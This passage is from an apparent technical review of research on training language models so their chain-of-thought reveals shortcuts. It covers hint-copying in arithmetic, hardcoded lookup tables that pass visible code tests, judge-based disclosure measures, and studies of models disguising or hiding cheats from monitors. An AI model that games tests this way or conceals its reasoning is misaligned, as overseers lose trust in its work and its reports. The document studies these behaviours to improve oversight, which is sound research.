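| 0.3 | +1 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.70 up | 0.53 up |
| 0.3 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.70 down | 0.80 down |

The shift tends to move the ratio away from the limit at which clipping would block these updates, so FACT mostly avoids the lost penalties that the update mask can cause. A single token's ratio can still move toward the limit, because the shift raises the loss of the whole response, not necessarily the loss of each token.

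In all four rows, FACT does more than vanilla RL to keep the probability away from 0.5. A token's probability changes little with the prompt when it is near 0 or 1, so the model can reduce the penalty by becoming more certain, without relying any less on the prompt. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this effect in a simple classifier, where the penalty can fade once the predictions are confident enough.

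### Why might the trace benefit?

The model also has to write the trace from the prompt. It can't work out 84 ÷ 12 × 5 without reading the numbers, so its trace should be sensitive to them, and FACT penalises this sensitivity along with any shortcut. Suppose that in the earlier example the gradient of 0.4 is for the arithmetic expression, which affects only the trace, and the gradient of −0.2 is for the guess, which affects only the answer. The expression would then account for 0.02 of the penalty and the guess for 0.01, so two thirds of the penalty would fall on the path that the method is supposed to protect.

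The perturbation may still favor the trace, because the answer has another source of information. If the trace has reached 35, an answer token can take that result from the trace, whose embeddings aren't perturbed. The first tokens of the trace can only draw on the prompt. A model that stopped reading the expression would write worse traces and lose reward, so the ordinary part of the loss should preserve the trace's dependence on the prompt more than the answer's direct dependence on it.

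This reasoning fits response 1, where the trace and the answer agree. It doesn't fit response 4, where the trace reached 30 but the model answered 35 and earned a reward. The words of that trace don't support 35, so the update mostly trains the model to find the guess despite the shift. If the model was already fairly sure of 35, the push towards it may even be stronger than in vanilla RL, as in the first row of the table. FACT could therefore make copying more robust when the trace is often wrong.

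In theory, FACT handles the hidden-state route better than the other three methods. It shifts the prompt before any attention takes place, so whatever the trace positions store from the prompt is shifted too. The penalty therefore covers both the direct path and the hidden-state route, leaving the text of the trace as the answer's only unperturbed source. A shift at a later layer would not affect what the trace positions had already stored.

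A more basic problem is that a model can be insensitive to small shifts in the prompt and still depend on the prompt. It could answer 35 for every small shift around a prompt with the guess 35, and 40 for every small shift around a prompt with the guess 40. It would then copy every guess and incur no penalty. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses similar training to make models robust to rewording, and such a model should still depend on the question's meaning. Whether a shift of 0.05 is enough to turn one guess into another depends on the distance between their embeddings, which Jia and colleagues don't report.

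FACT made models disclose their shortcuts more often than vanilla RL in both the arithmetic and code tasks, so the net effect there seems to favour the trace. But the experiments don't show why. Jia and colleagues report no comparison of layers or values of ε on the same model, and they don't separate the trace's loss from the answer's. It would help to test a version that computes the trace's loss from the ordinary prompt and only the answer's loss from the shifted one.

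They also don't report a control that uses random noise. Noise of the same size wouldn't consistently raise the loss, but it would still make the prompt less reliable than the trace. If random noise worked as well as FACT, the adversarial direction would be unnecessary, and so would the extra backward pass that finds it.

### From images to hidden states

Researchers originally used adversarial perturbations to make models handle their input more reliably, and that input was the model's only source of information. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of images perturbed with one step of the fast gradient sign method. When they trained the same kind of network on such images, the error rate fell to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise instead made little difference, with error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for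 two kinds of noise. Their loss gave the original and perturbed images equal weight, whereas the description of FACT includes only the perturbed loss.

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applied adversarial training to text by perturbing word embeddings. A perturbed embedding generally matches no word, so the paper presented the method as a way to stabilise a classifier rather than a defence against malicious input. A variant that can also learn from unlabelled text reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.4 to about 5.9 per cent. Every adversarial method tested outperformed every random-noise control.

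A network can make a perturbation of fixed size insignificant by enlarging its embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues also normalised the embeddings. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this happen in some networks when they perturbed hidden layers. Jia and colleagues don't mention normalising, but their models' embeddings probably grew too little for this to matter, because AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, and their learning rate was at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the tasks where they used FACT.

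Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden states deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it against failures for which they had no examples, on the theory that these are easier to trigger through hidden states than through inputs. In transformers, perturbing a relatively early layer worked best. The reported runs of FACT perturb the embeddings instead, an older method that *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) distinguishes from latent adversarial training.

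FACT is also untargeted, meaning it raises the loss without steering the model towards a particular answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead perturbed the prompt's hidden states to elicit specific harmful responses, and trained the model to refuse anyway. With Llama 3 8B, combining this with perturbed embeddings reduced the success rate of one automated attack to 3.3 per cent, from 14.3 per cent under ordinary refusal training. The MMLU score also fell, from 63.9 to 61.3 per cent. Untargeted training did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. A targeted version of FACT could steer the model towards the professor's guess, but researchers would need to know the shortcut in advance, so the method would no longer be task-agnostic.

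A single gradient step is a weak way to find the worst perturbation. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the fast gradient sign method was meant to be fast rather than optimal, and several smaller steps work better. Later work on language models often takes more steps. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 steps for latent adversarial training, which it applies at the embeddings and three deeper layers.

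Training against one step can also give a false impression of robustness. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that models trained this way resist attacks based on their own gradients better than attacks made without access to the model. This happens because the gradient at the input stops pointing towards the changes that do the most harm, an effect usually called gradient masking (unrelated to the gradient mask of Jia and colleagues). Under FACT, the same effect could lower Grad-DE while the model still followed hints, so tests that change the hint itself are more informative.

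Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, hidden behaviours that a specific input triggers, in a language model and then trained it on examples without the triggers. In some configurations, perturbing the embeddings or the hidden states during this training made the model more susceptible to its trojans. FACT might similarly strengthen a shortcut that never comes up in training. Jia and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because they didn't run FACT on DAPO-Math, the one task in which the hints appeared only at test time.

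## Do the methods expose reliance on hints?

Jia and colleagues tested their methods with hints in two experiments. In the first, a small model saw hints throughout training and could earn rewards by copying them. In the second, a larger model trained on mathematics without hints and saw wrong hints only during testing.

### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

Jia and colleagues trained the small model, Gemma 3 1B (1 billion parameters), on multiplication and division problems from the DeepMind Mathematics Dataset, a collection of computer-generated exercises. According to their appendix, however, the model trained on the full dataset, which includes other kinds of problem, so the exact training set is unclear. Each prompt contained the words "A Stanford professor guessed" and a number, which was right 75 per cent of the time. The model received a reward of 1 for a numerically correct answer.

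If *r* is the model's accuracy when the guess is right and *w* its accuracy when the guess is wrong, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = 0.75\,r + 0.25\,w$$

A model that copies every guess has an *r* of 1 and a *w* of 0, so its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. A model that ignores the guesses and solves three quarters of the problems has the same overall accuracy. Jia and colleagues therefore tracked three other measures as well:

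- the hint mention rate, which is the share of traces that contain the hint's value
- the wrong-hint following rate, which is the share of prompts with a wrong guess on which the model gives that guess as its answer
- accuracy on prompts with a wrong guess

The last two don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because the model can reject the guess and still get the arithmetic wrong.

Under vanilla RL, overall accuracy levelled off near 75 per cent. The wrong-hint following rate climbed sharply during training, while the hint mention rate stayed low and unstable. The model had learned to copy the number in the professor's hint, usually without writing that number in its trace.

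The update mask, the gradient mask, the CoT-only gradient and FACT all raised the hint mention rate substantially. Most of them levelled off near 75 per cent overall accuracy, as a model that copies hints would. On prompts with a wrong guess, the CoT-only gradient was substantially more accurate than vanilla RL and the other three methods, so it seems to have taught the model to do more of the arithmetic itself. This fits the method's design, which prevents a reward for a copied answer from directly training the weights through their use at answer positions.

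Jia and colleagues plot these results as curves, with no table of final values for the arithmetic task, and report no repeated runs with different random seeds. The difference from vanilla RL appears on several measures, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but a single run per method is weak evidence for ranking the four methods.

### What counts as a mention?

A more serious weakness of the hint mention rate is that a trace counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hint's value, even if the model never refers to the professor. When the guess is right, a model that solves the problem and writes down the result therefore counts as mentioning the hint.

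Four imaginary models illustrate the problem. Suppose that a wrong guess never turns up in a trace by coincidence:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Wrong guesses followed | Hint mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem and writes the result in its trace | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Copies every guess and credits the professor in its trace | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies every guess and writes it in its trace as its own result | 75% | 100% | 100% |
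| Copies every guess and writes no result in its trace | 75% | 100% | 0% |

The model that solves every problem has a mention rate of 75 per cent although it never uses the hint. The model that credits the professor and the one that presents the guess as its own result have the same score, although only the first model's trace shows where the answer came from. Coincidences could raise the rate further. For example, if the professor guesses 5 for 84 ÷ 12 × 5, the trace will contain a 5 as soon as the model copies out the problem.

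When a model copies every guess, its answer always equals the hint, so the mention rate is the share of traces that contain the model's own final answer. The low rate under vanilla RL therefore means that the model often gave an answer that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. The higher rates under the four methods suggest that the methods largely corrected this, but don't show that the traces disclosed where the number came from.

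Disclosure matters because a reader may not notice that a trace is biased if it never mentions the hint. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes informal tests in which other models looked for the flaw in such traces. Weak models consistently missed it, and even frontier models that could easily answer the question without the trace often agreed with the flawed reasoning.

*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* uses a stricter standard. It tested 30 models on multiple-choice questions with hints, using an automated system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A judge model counted a hint as disclosed only if the trace referred to the hint itself and relied on it to reach the answer, so stating the same option as the hint didn't count.

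By this standard, all 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap arose because a model can solve a question it previously got wrong without relying on the hint, which leaves it nothing to disclose. The researcher asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped the roughly 41 per cent that the model answered correctly at least once, which reduced the median gap to 19 points. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model used a right hint, and three quarters of the hints in the arithmetic task were right. A better measure for that task would cover only responses that follow a wrong guess and require the trace to refer to the professor.

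Using a judge model adds uncertainty. On the same transcripts, Claude 3 Opus found much less disclosure than the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and without reliable labels nobody can tell which was right. Searching for a number at least gives the same result every time.

### Editing the hint in the prompt or the trace

Jia and colleagues recognised that a trace could mention the hint without the mention having any effect on the answer, so they also ran a causal test. They changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each edit shifted the model's distribution over answers. With *KL*-trace for the shift after editing the trace and *KL*-prompt for the shift after editing the prompt, the score is

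$$\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{trace}} - \text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{trace}} + \text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}$$

The score ranges from −1, when only the prompt edit shifts the distribution, to +1, when only the trace edit does. If editing the trace shifts the distribution by 0.6 nats and editing the prompt shifts it by 0.2, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

They edited each hint by reversing its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random value, so a hint of 35 would become −35, 70 or perhaps 12. Under vanilla RL, the score became increasingly negative during training for all three edits. With the CoT-only gradient and both masks, it stayed near or above zero. FACT improved on vanilla RL, but less uniformly across the edits.

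FACT's weaker result is not surprising, because turning 35 into 70 is probably a much larger change than the perturbations used in training.

A score near zero means that the two edits had similar effects. Unless both effects were small, the answer still depended substantially on the prompt. Jia and colleagues conclude that the methods shift what determines the answer onto the path through the trace. That seems right relative to vanilla RL, but the shift is only partial for a method that scores near zero.

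The test resolves part of the doubt about mentions. If a model copied the hint's value from the prompt and ignored it in the trace, changing the value in the trace would not affect the answer, and the score would be close to −1. Scores near or above zero suggest that the value in the trace influenced the answer.

But the test can't distinguish an open mention of a hint from a disguised one. Suppose the imaginary model copies the professor's guess into its trace, presents it as its own result, and takes its final answer from there. Changing the number in the trace then changes the answer, while changing it in the prompt has no effect because the test keeps the old trace. The model gets a perfect score of +1, even though its answer came from the professor's guess and a reader of the trace wouldn't know. To detect this, researchers would have to change the hint in the prompt, let the model write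 a new trace, and check whether that trace explains the change in the answer.

A high score also doesn't show that the reasoning before the last number in the trace matters. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. When the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in the trace at least 96 per cent of the time. On problems the models had solved, Liu then replaced the correct result in the trace with a wrong number and left the intermediate steps correct. Accuracy fell to about 8 per cent for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and to 1 per cent for Gemma 2 2B. Corrupting the intermediate steps while keeping the correct result barely lowered accuracy.

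If Gemma 3 1B behaves the same way, changing the last number in its trace would change its answer even if it had ignored every earlier step. The comparison is uncertain because Gemma 2 2B copied more selectively than the other models. When Liu inserted an extra wrong number after the correct result, Qwen and Llama copied it in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, and Gemma 2 2B copied it in 12 to 19 per cent.

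The wording around the number also matters. Qwen copied an extra number 89 per cent of the time when the trace presented it as the answer, and 45 per cent when it stood alone. A trace that reads "the professor guessed 40, but the result is 35" is honest and uses the hint correctly. Yet changing either the 40 in the trace or the guess in the prompt should have little effect on the answer, so the score would be a ratio of two tiny numbers and could fall almost anywhere between −1 and +1.

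Jia and colleagues also don't explain how they edited traces that lacked the hint's value, which were common under vanilla RL. If they counted the effect of the missing edit as zero, each of these traces would score −1 whenever the prompt had any influence, and the causal score would partly repeat the mention rate. If they left these traces out, the vanilla RL score would come from an unusual minority of responses.

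The general metrics agree with the behavioural results. Compared with vanilla RL, the methods lowered answer entropy and Grad-DE and raised Grad-Nec. The two gradient measures improved most clearly under the CoT-only gradient. Some of this agreement may arise simply because the trace states the final answer. Such a trace is more likely to contain the hint's value and makes a reference model more certain of the answer. It also gives the answer tokens a number to attend to, which could raise both the causal score and Grad-Nec. The measures are therefore good evidence that the methods made the model write its answer in the trace and use it when answering, but much weaker evidence that the model disclosed the hint.

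### Hints that appear only after training

In the arithmetic task, the methods might have taught the model how to treat one particular hint, so Jia and colleagues checked whether the benefit carries over to hints a model has never seen. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the general mathematics problems in DAPO-Math-17K, without hints. During training, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, both as written and with a wrong hint added.

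The researchers compared only vanilla RL and the CoT-only gradient. They judged that the two masks needed too much memory for responses of this length, and they give no reason for leaving out FACT. The evidence on unfamiliar hints therefore covers only one of the four methods.

On problems without hints, the two models were equally accurate throughout training, so the CoT-only gradient had no visible cost in mathematical ability. They also followed wrong hints at similar rates. The difference was in the traces of responses that followed a hint:

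| Measure | Vanilla RL | CoT-only gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without hints | similar | similar |
| Wrong hints followed | similar | similar |
| Implicit disclosure when following | declined | levelled off near 0.9 |
| Explicit disclosure when following | declined | stable |

The paper doesn't define implicit and explicit disclosure for this task. In the arithmetic task, Jia and colleagues call disclosure "implicit" when the trace contains the hint's value, so explicit disclosure presumably requires the trace to refer to the hint itself.

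If so, the doubt about mentions is even stronger here. Every response in this comparison gave the hint's value as its answer, so any trace that contains the model's final answer counts as an implicit disclosure. The figure of 0.9 would mean only that about nine in ten traces contained that answer.

A low rate of implicit disclosure is more informative than a high one, because a trace that never mentions the answer doesn't account for it. Under vanilla RL, a growing share of these responses had such traces. The model may have worked out one number and then answered with another, or ended its trace without a result.

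The decline might still have little to do with hints. Vanilla RL may have trained the model to state its result only in the final answer, which would lower implicit disclosure even if the model used hints as before. The CoT-only gradient produced lower answer entropy, lower Grad-DE and higher Grad-Nec both on the whole test set and among the responses that followed hints. This would fit a general difference in where the two models write their results. Researchers could check this by counting how often each model's traces contain its final answer when there is no hint.

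Explicit disclosure is better evidence, since a model can't achieve it just by writing down its answer. The rate of explicit disclosure stayed stable under the CoT-only gradient but fell under vanilla RL, so the method appears to have preserved a behavior the model had before training rather than created a new one. How much disclosure it preserved is less clear, because Jia and colleagues don't give a number for the explicit rate in their text or explain how they identified explicit disclosures.

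Some of the fall in explicit disclosure under vanilla RL could come from traces that the hint biased step by step without being mentioned. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that in some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. This explanation fits the fall in implicit disclosure less well, because a trace that reaches the hinted answer step by step would normally state that answer.

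All the hints in this test were wrong, which may also have inflated both models' disclosure rates. The 30 models in the Redwood experiment disclosed wrong hints more readily than correct ones.

### Visible reliance and reduced reliance

In the arithmetic task, the CoT-only gradient made the model more accurate when the professor was wrong, so it probably reduced the model's reliance on hints as well as making the copied number visible. On DAPO-Math, however, it had no clear effect on how often the model followed a wrong hint.

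The difference in training could explain this. The arithmetic model was exposed to many wrong guesses during training, and its reward depended on answering those problems correctly. The DAPO-Math model was trained without hints, so it was never rewarded or penalized for relying on one.

Disclosing reliance on a hint helps only someone who reads the trace. Suppose two models each follow 200 of 1,000 wrong hints, and one discloses its reliance in 90 per cent of these cases and the other in 50 per cent. A monitor that catches every disclosure would miss 20 wrong answers from the first model and 100 from the second. A user who sees only the answers would get 200 wrong answers from either model.

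With 200 cases, the sampling error for a rate of 90 per cent would be only about two percentage points. Random variation between training runs could be much larger, and Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs for DAPO-Math either.

Results from other models suggest that vanilla RL doesn't always make models less open about hints. In *where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot found that the share of OLMo-3's hint-following responses that concealed the hint rose from 43 per cent to above 50 per cent during preference training, then stayed about the same during reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues saw a slight late fall in monitorability with mathematics alone, which is closer to the DAPO-Math result.

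Dhoot also found borderline cases that make disclosures hard to count. The hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, next to a field with the question's success rate. A language model classified the transcripts and found that, after reinforcement learning, 72 per cent of the responses that followed the hint justified their choice by the surrounding metadata without citing the key. A reader would learn from these responses that the metadata had influenced the answer, but not that it had contained the answer.

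### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No independent group appears to have published a replication of either experiment since Jia and colleagues released their paper in May 2026. Singhal and Kumar report the closest result on the baseline. They deliberately trained the same Gemma model to conceal hints but didn't test any of the four methods. Wang and colleagues pursue a similar goal with CASE, but train on prepared examples instead of with reinforcement learning.

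Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, cite the paper and dispute that faithful traces imply effective monitoring. In one experiment, they gave models factual questions with a hint from an authority, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed in a small set of cases. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment didn't show that the trace had helped.

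The same control would be useful for Jia and colleagues' experiments. Someone who knows the planted hint can detect a copied answer by comparing the answer with the hint, without reading the trace. The trace becomes valuable when the monitor hasn't been told which part of the prompt might mislead the model. A stronger test would give one monitor the traces from each method without identifying the hint, and compare its performance with that of a monitor given only the question and the answer.

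Li and colleagues also found that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information. They gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it, including the reasoning trace, and the reference answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model's analyses, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42 per cent of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53 per cent of the time. Judging a security analysis is harder than noticing a reference to a professor, but the result is a reason not to treat a disclosure rate as a detection rate.

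Jia and colleagues have published their code, and the arithmetic experiment uses a small model with responses of at most 512 tokens. Repeating it with several random seeds and a stricter definition of what counts as a mention should take relatively little work and compute.

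## Do the methods expose cheating on code tests?

In the arithmetic task, a correct guess and a correct calculation give the same number, so the answer alone can't show whether the model copied. In Jia and colleagues' code-repair experiment, the model has to fix a faulty program, and any cheating is visible in the program it submits. The researchers could therefore pick out the responses in which the model cheated and check what their traces contained.

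### Repairing programs against visible tests

The problems come from Code Contests, DeepMind's collection of competitive programming tasks. Each prompt contains a buggy program and several assertions, which are tests that pair an input with its expected output. The reward depends only on these visible tests. Hidden tests with other inputs show whether the repair works in general.

In the paper's example, the program should report whether a small grid of symbols occurs inside a larger one. One of its bugs is that it stops searching too early. If the larger grid has three rows and the smaller one has two, the smaller grid could start in either of two rows, but the program tries only one. The model can repair the search, or it can write something like this:

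```python
def solve(grid):
    if grid == VISIBLE_INPUT_1:
        return "Yes"
    if grid == VISIBLE_INPUT_2:
        return "No"
    # and so on for all eight visible tests
```

This lookup table passes every visible test and returns nothing for any other grid. The prompt in the example told the model not to hardcode the test inputs, but the reward did not depend on following that instruction.

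Coding agents do this outside such experiments too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "visible-test overfitting" among the ways agents pass a check without doing the intended work. Its example is subtler than a lookup table. In a patch to Carbon, a PHP date library, an agent wrote a condition to fit the configuration that a visible test happened to use. Searching for copied inputs would not find this. A lookup table is the crudest form of the behaviour, so it should be among the easiest to recognise in a trace.

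Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. With the 4B model, they sampled four responses to each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates before sampling again. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

In the 4B runs, the visible pass rate quickly approached 1 under every method, while the hidden pass rate levelled off at around 0.32. The share of lookup tables rose along with the visible pass rate. If the pass rates count whole programs, about two thirds of the programs that earned the reward were wrong.

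None of the methods stopped the model from cheating, not even the CoT-only gradient, which had made the arithmetic model more accurate when the professor was wrong. The rewards probably explain the difference. The arithmetic model lost its reward when it copied a wrong guess, but a correctly written lookup table always passes the visible tests. Once all four responses to a prompt pass every visible test, the model learns nothing more from them, so training can't replace the tables with real repairs.

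### How often the table appears in the trace

The disclosure rate in this experiment is the share of lookup-table solutions whose trace also contains lookup code. Jia and colleagues detected the lookup code with pattern-matching rules. They also asked a language model whether each trace explicitly revealed the shortcut, for instance by hardcoding the visible tests or building a lookup table, or described only a genuine repair.

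| Method | Lookup code in the trace | Disclosure according to the judge | Grad-DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RL | almost never | fell quickly to almost never | high |
| Gradient mask | almost never | fell during training | high |
| Update mask | much more often | better than vanilla RL, but unsteady | lower |
| FACT | much more often | better than vanilla RL, but unsteady | lower |
| CoT-only gradient | much more often, and the steadiest | nearly complete when the model cheated | lower |

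With the three methods that worked, disclosure rose sharply just as the model began to use lookup tables. The judge's results give one disclosure rate for all responses and another for only those in which the model cheated. The second measures openness better, because the first also depends on how often the model cheats. If 60 per cent of responses contain a lookup table and 90 per cent of those disclose it, the overall rate is only 54 per cent.

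In the 12B runs, the visible pass rate also approached its maximum, the hidden pass rate stopped well below it, and models trained with vanilla RL or the gradient mask almost never put the table in the trace. Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so this agreement between two model sizes is the best evidence that the differences weren't due to chance. But both models belong to the same family and were trained on the same task, so the agreement doesn't show that other models would behave the same way.

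The structural measures mostly agree with the disclosure rates. At 4B, the CoT-only gradient gave the lowest answer entropy, while the update mask and FACT gave the highest Grad-Nec. But as in the arithmetic task, a trace that contains the finished answer would produce such results almost automatically, and a long block of code can further raise the trace's share of the gradient. The measures therefore support the claim that the answer comes from the trace, but they add little evidence about what a reader can learn from the trace.

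### Drafting a table and admitting to one

Jia and colleagues print four traces for the grid problem, one each from models trained with vanilla RL, the update mask, the CoT-only gradient and FACT. All four models submitted a lookup table.

The vanilla trace lists inputs the program supposedly fails to handle, repeats itself 11 times and recommends a sliding window, which is a valid way to search a grid. It contains no lookup code and none of the test inputs. Someone who read only this trace would expect an honest repair.

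The other three traces contain the table. In one, the model writes that the program reads the dimensions wrongly and searches the wrong ranges. In the other two, much as in the vanilla trace, the model writes that the program doesn't handle some inputs. Each model then writes "Here is a corrected version" and produces a program that compares the input with the visible tests. None of the models mentions that it has stopped trying to repair the program, or that the prompt forbids comparing the input with the tests.

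The simplest reading is that these models drafted their answer in the trace and then copied it out. This meets the structural definition of faithfulness, because the information about the tests passes through the words of the trace before it reaches the answer. The draft also helps a monitor who reads code. More generally, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that a trace can contain useful evidence even if it omits causes or justifies a decision after the fact. But the trace shows what the model submitted without explaining why, and it describes the table as a correction, so it is not an admission of cheating.

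That description may not be an attempt to deceive, since a small model may write "Here is a corrected version" before whatever code it produces. Either way, the disclosure rate can't distinguish a model that cheats openly from one that describes its cheating as a repair. The pattern-matching rules could also miss an admission made without code, such as a plain statement that the model will return the expected outputs.

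The judge corrects that last fault, and its results show that the finding doesn't depend on a particular way of writing a table. The larger question remains open, because the judge also counts constructing a lookup table in the trace as revealing the strategy. A trace like the three in the example would presumably pass, so a disclosure rate near 100% could mean that nearly all the traces contain a draft of the table.

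A finer set of labels exists. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also used GRPO on problems from Code Contests, with tests that the models could defeat in other ways. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the traces of cheating responses into three groups:

- A trace **acknowledges** the cheat if it makes the method visible, whether or not it calls it cheating.
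- A trace **disguises** the cheat if it describes the method but gives it a false, legitimate purpose.
- A trace **hides** the cheat if it reads like a normal attempt at the problem.

On 150 traces from one model, the judge agreed with a human annotator 93 per cent of the time.

The vanilla trace in the grid example clearly hides the cheat. The other three traces are on the border between acknowledging and disguising it, because the table is visible but falsely described. Jia and colleagues' judge had no separate category for such cases.

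Hu and colleagues also found that disclosure can vary a lot under the same kind of training. Some of their prompts described the available cheats, with or without forbidding them. In other runs, the prompt never mentioned cheating, and the model had learned about the cheats from documents earlier in training.

| Model | Source of knowledge about the cheats | Acknowledged | Disguised | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
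| Gemma 3 12B | Prompt describes them | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Prompt describes and forbids them | 88.6% | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Earlier training documents | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Prompt describes them | 97.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Prompt describes and forbids them | 0% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Earlier training documents | 69.8% | 1.4% | 28.8% |

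The same Gemma model could be completely open or completely silent about its cheating, depending on where it had learned to cheat. So its silence under vanilla RL in Jia and colleagues' experiment is not a fixed trait. The instruction against lookup tables might have contributed to the silence, as a ban did with Qwen, although a ban had little effect on Gemma 3 12B.

When the prompt added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat in these ways, Qwen disguised 61 per cent of its cheats. When asked about these ways of cheating in general, it still recognised them as cheating, but it tended to describe its own use of them as a precaution against cheating. A false description in a trace therefore doesn't show that the model didn't understand what it was doing.

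Jia and colleagues could use their existing responses to distinguish drafting a cheat from admitting to it, by deleting the code from each trace and showing the judge only the prose. In the three published traces, the judge would find only complaints about bugs. They could also change one expected output in the drafted table from "Yes" to "No" and check whether the submitted table changes too. This would show whether the model copies its draft or writes the table again from the prompt. They report such an editing test only for arithmetic.

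A drafted table adds less evidence if the monitor can also see the submitted program, because a simple program can detect the same table there. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, extracts the fixed strings and numbers from a submission and looks for matches among the tests. A person then judges each match. In the grid example, any honest solution would match on "Yes" and "No", but not on rows of the test grids. *TestJack* treats signs of intent in the agent's transcript as supporting evidence only.

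A trace that repeats the table adds almost nothing for a monitor that can already see the program. A trace would add more if it explained why the model chose the table, or if it contained a draft of a cheat that couldn't be recognised in the answer. The experiment doesn't test either case. Showing the table in the trace most clearly benefits someone who reads the trace to understand the program, because vanilla RL's description of a sliding window would mislead that reader and a visible table might not.

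### Why one gradient restriction worked and the other failed

Both the gradient mask and the CoT-only gradient leave the forward pass unchanged and restrict what the model learns from it. Yet models trained with the gradient mask were as silent about the table as those trained with vanilla RL, while models trained with the CoT-only gradient disclosed it most consistently. Jia and colleagues don't explain the difference. The softmax loophole may have weakened the gradient mask, but the weights at answer positions are the more likely cause, and the nature of the task suggests why.

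To submit a lookup table, a model needs to copy the tests from the prompt and choose a table over a repair. The gradient mask mainly blocks learning to attend to the tests, but language models can already copy text from a prompt before this training, so they have little left to learn about that. The model learns from the reward to choose a table, and when the trace contains no draft, it makes that choice while writing the answer. The gradient mask still lets training update the weights used at that point, so the model can learn to write a table directly in the answer almost as easily as in vanilla RL.

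Under the CoT-only gradient, a rewarded table that appears only in the answer can't train the weights through their use at answer positions. A table drafted in the trace can train them, because each of its tokens is at a trace position and shares the response's positive advantage. The method therefore directly reinforces cheating only when it is drafted in the trace. This would produce the observed disclosure without any pressure on the model to be candid. The wording of the published traces fits this explanation, but training a model to admit reward hacking requires a different signal.

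Answer length may explain why the gradient mask did better in arithmetic, where it made traces contain the hint's value more often. An arithmetic answer is only a few tokens long, so answer positions contribute only a small part of each update. A repaired program can be as long as the trace or longer, so much more of the update comes from answer positions, where the gradient mask doesn't restrict the weights. If this explanation is right, the gradient mask should work less well as answers get longer. Researchers could test this by training the arithmetic model to give its result in a paragraph instead of a single number.

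## What happens when the answer is cut off from the question?

The update mask, the gradient mask, the CoT-only gradient and FACT apply only during training, so nothing enforces the learned behavior afterward. Some stricter designs also restrict the model whenever it answers. In Markovian training, the question is deleted and the model predicts the answer from the words of the trace, while CASE masks the question as the model writes its answer.

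### Predicting the answer from the text alone

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have a model read a question and write a trace of limited length. They then remove the question, and the same model has to predict the answer from the text of the trace alone. In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace.

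This blocks the hidden-state route as well as the direct path. The network discards the hidden states it computed with the question present and computes new ones from the words of the trace. If the trace consisted of 100 dots, the new hidden states would be the same for every question, so the dots would carry no information about the question, unlike in DeepSeek V3.

The reward measures how probable the trace makes the correct answer *A*, which comes from the dataset. With *P* for the question, *C* for the trace, *p*_θ for the model in training and *p*₀ for a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own trace *C*₀, the reward is

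$$R = \ln p_\theta(A \mid C) - \ln p_0(A \mid C_0)$$

The model's weights affect this reward in two ways, since they determine which trace the model writes and how it reads that trace afterwards. The gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(C \mid P) + \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(A \mid C)\,\big]$$

The left-hand term makes high-reward traces more likely. The right-hand term trains the model to predict the correct answer from the trace it generated. In practice, Viteri and colleagues convert the rewards into advantages within a group of traces, as GRPO does. The frozen model generates only one trace per group, so its contribution is the same for every member and cancels out.

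Suppose four traces give a one-token answer these probabilities:

| Probability of the correct answer | Log-probability | Advantage of the trace | Relative push towards the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.22 | +1.34 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.92 | +0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.45 | 0.8 |
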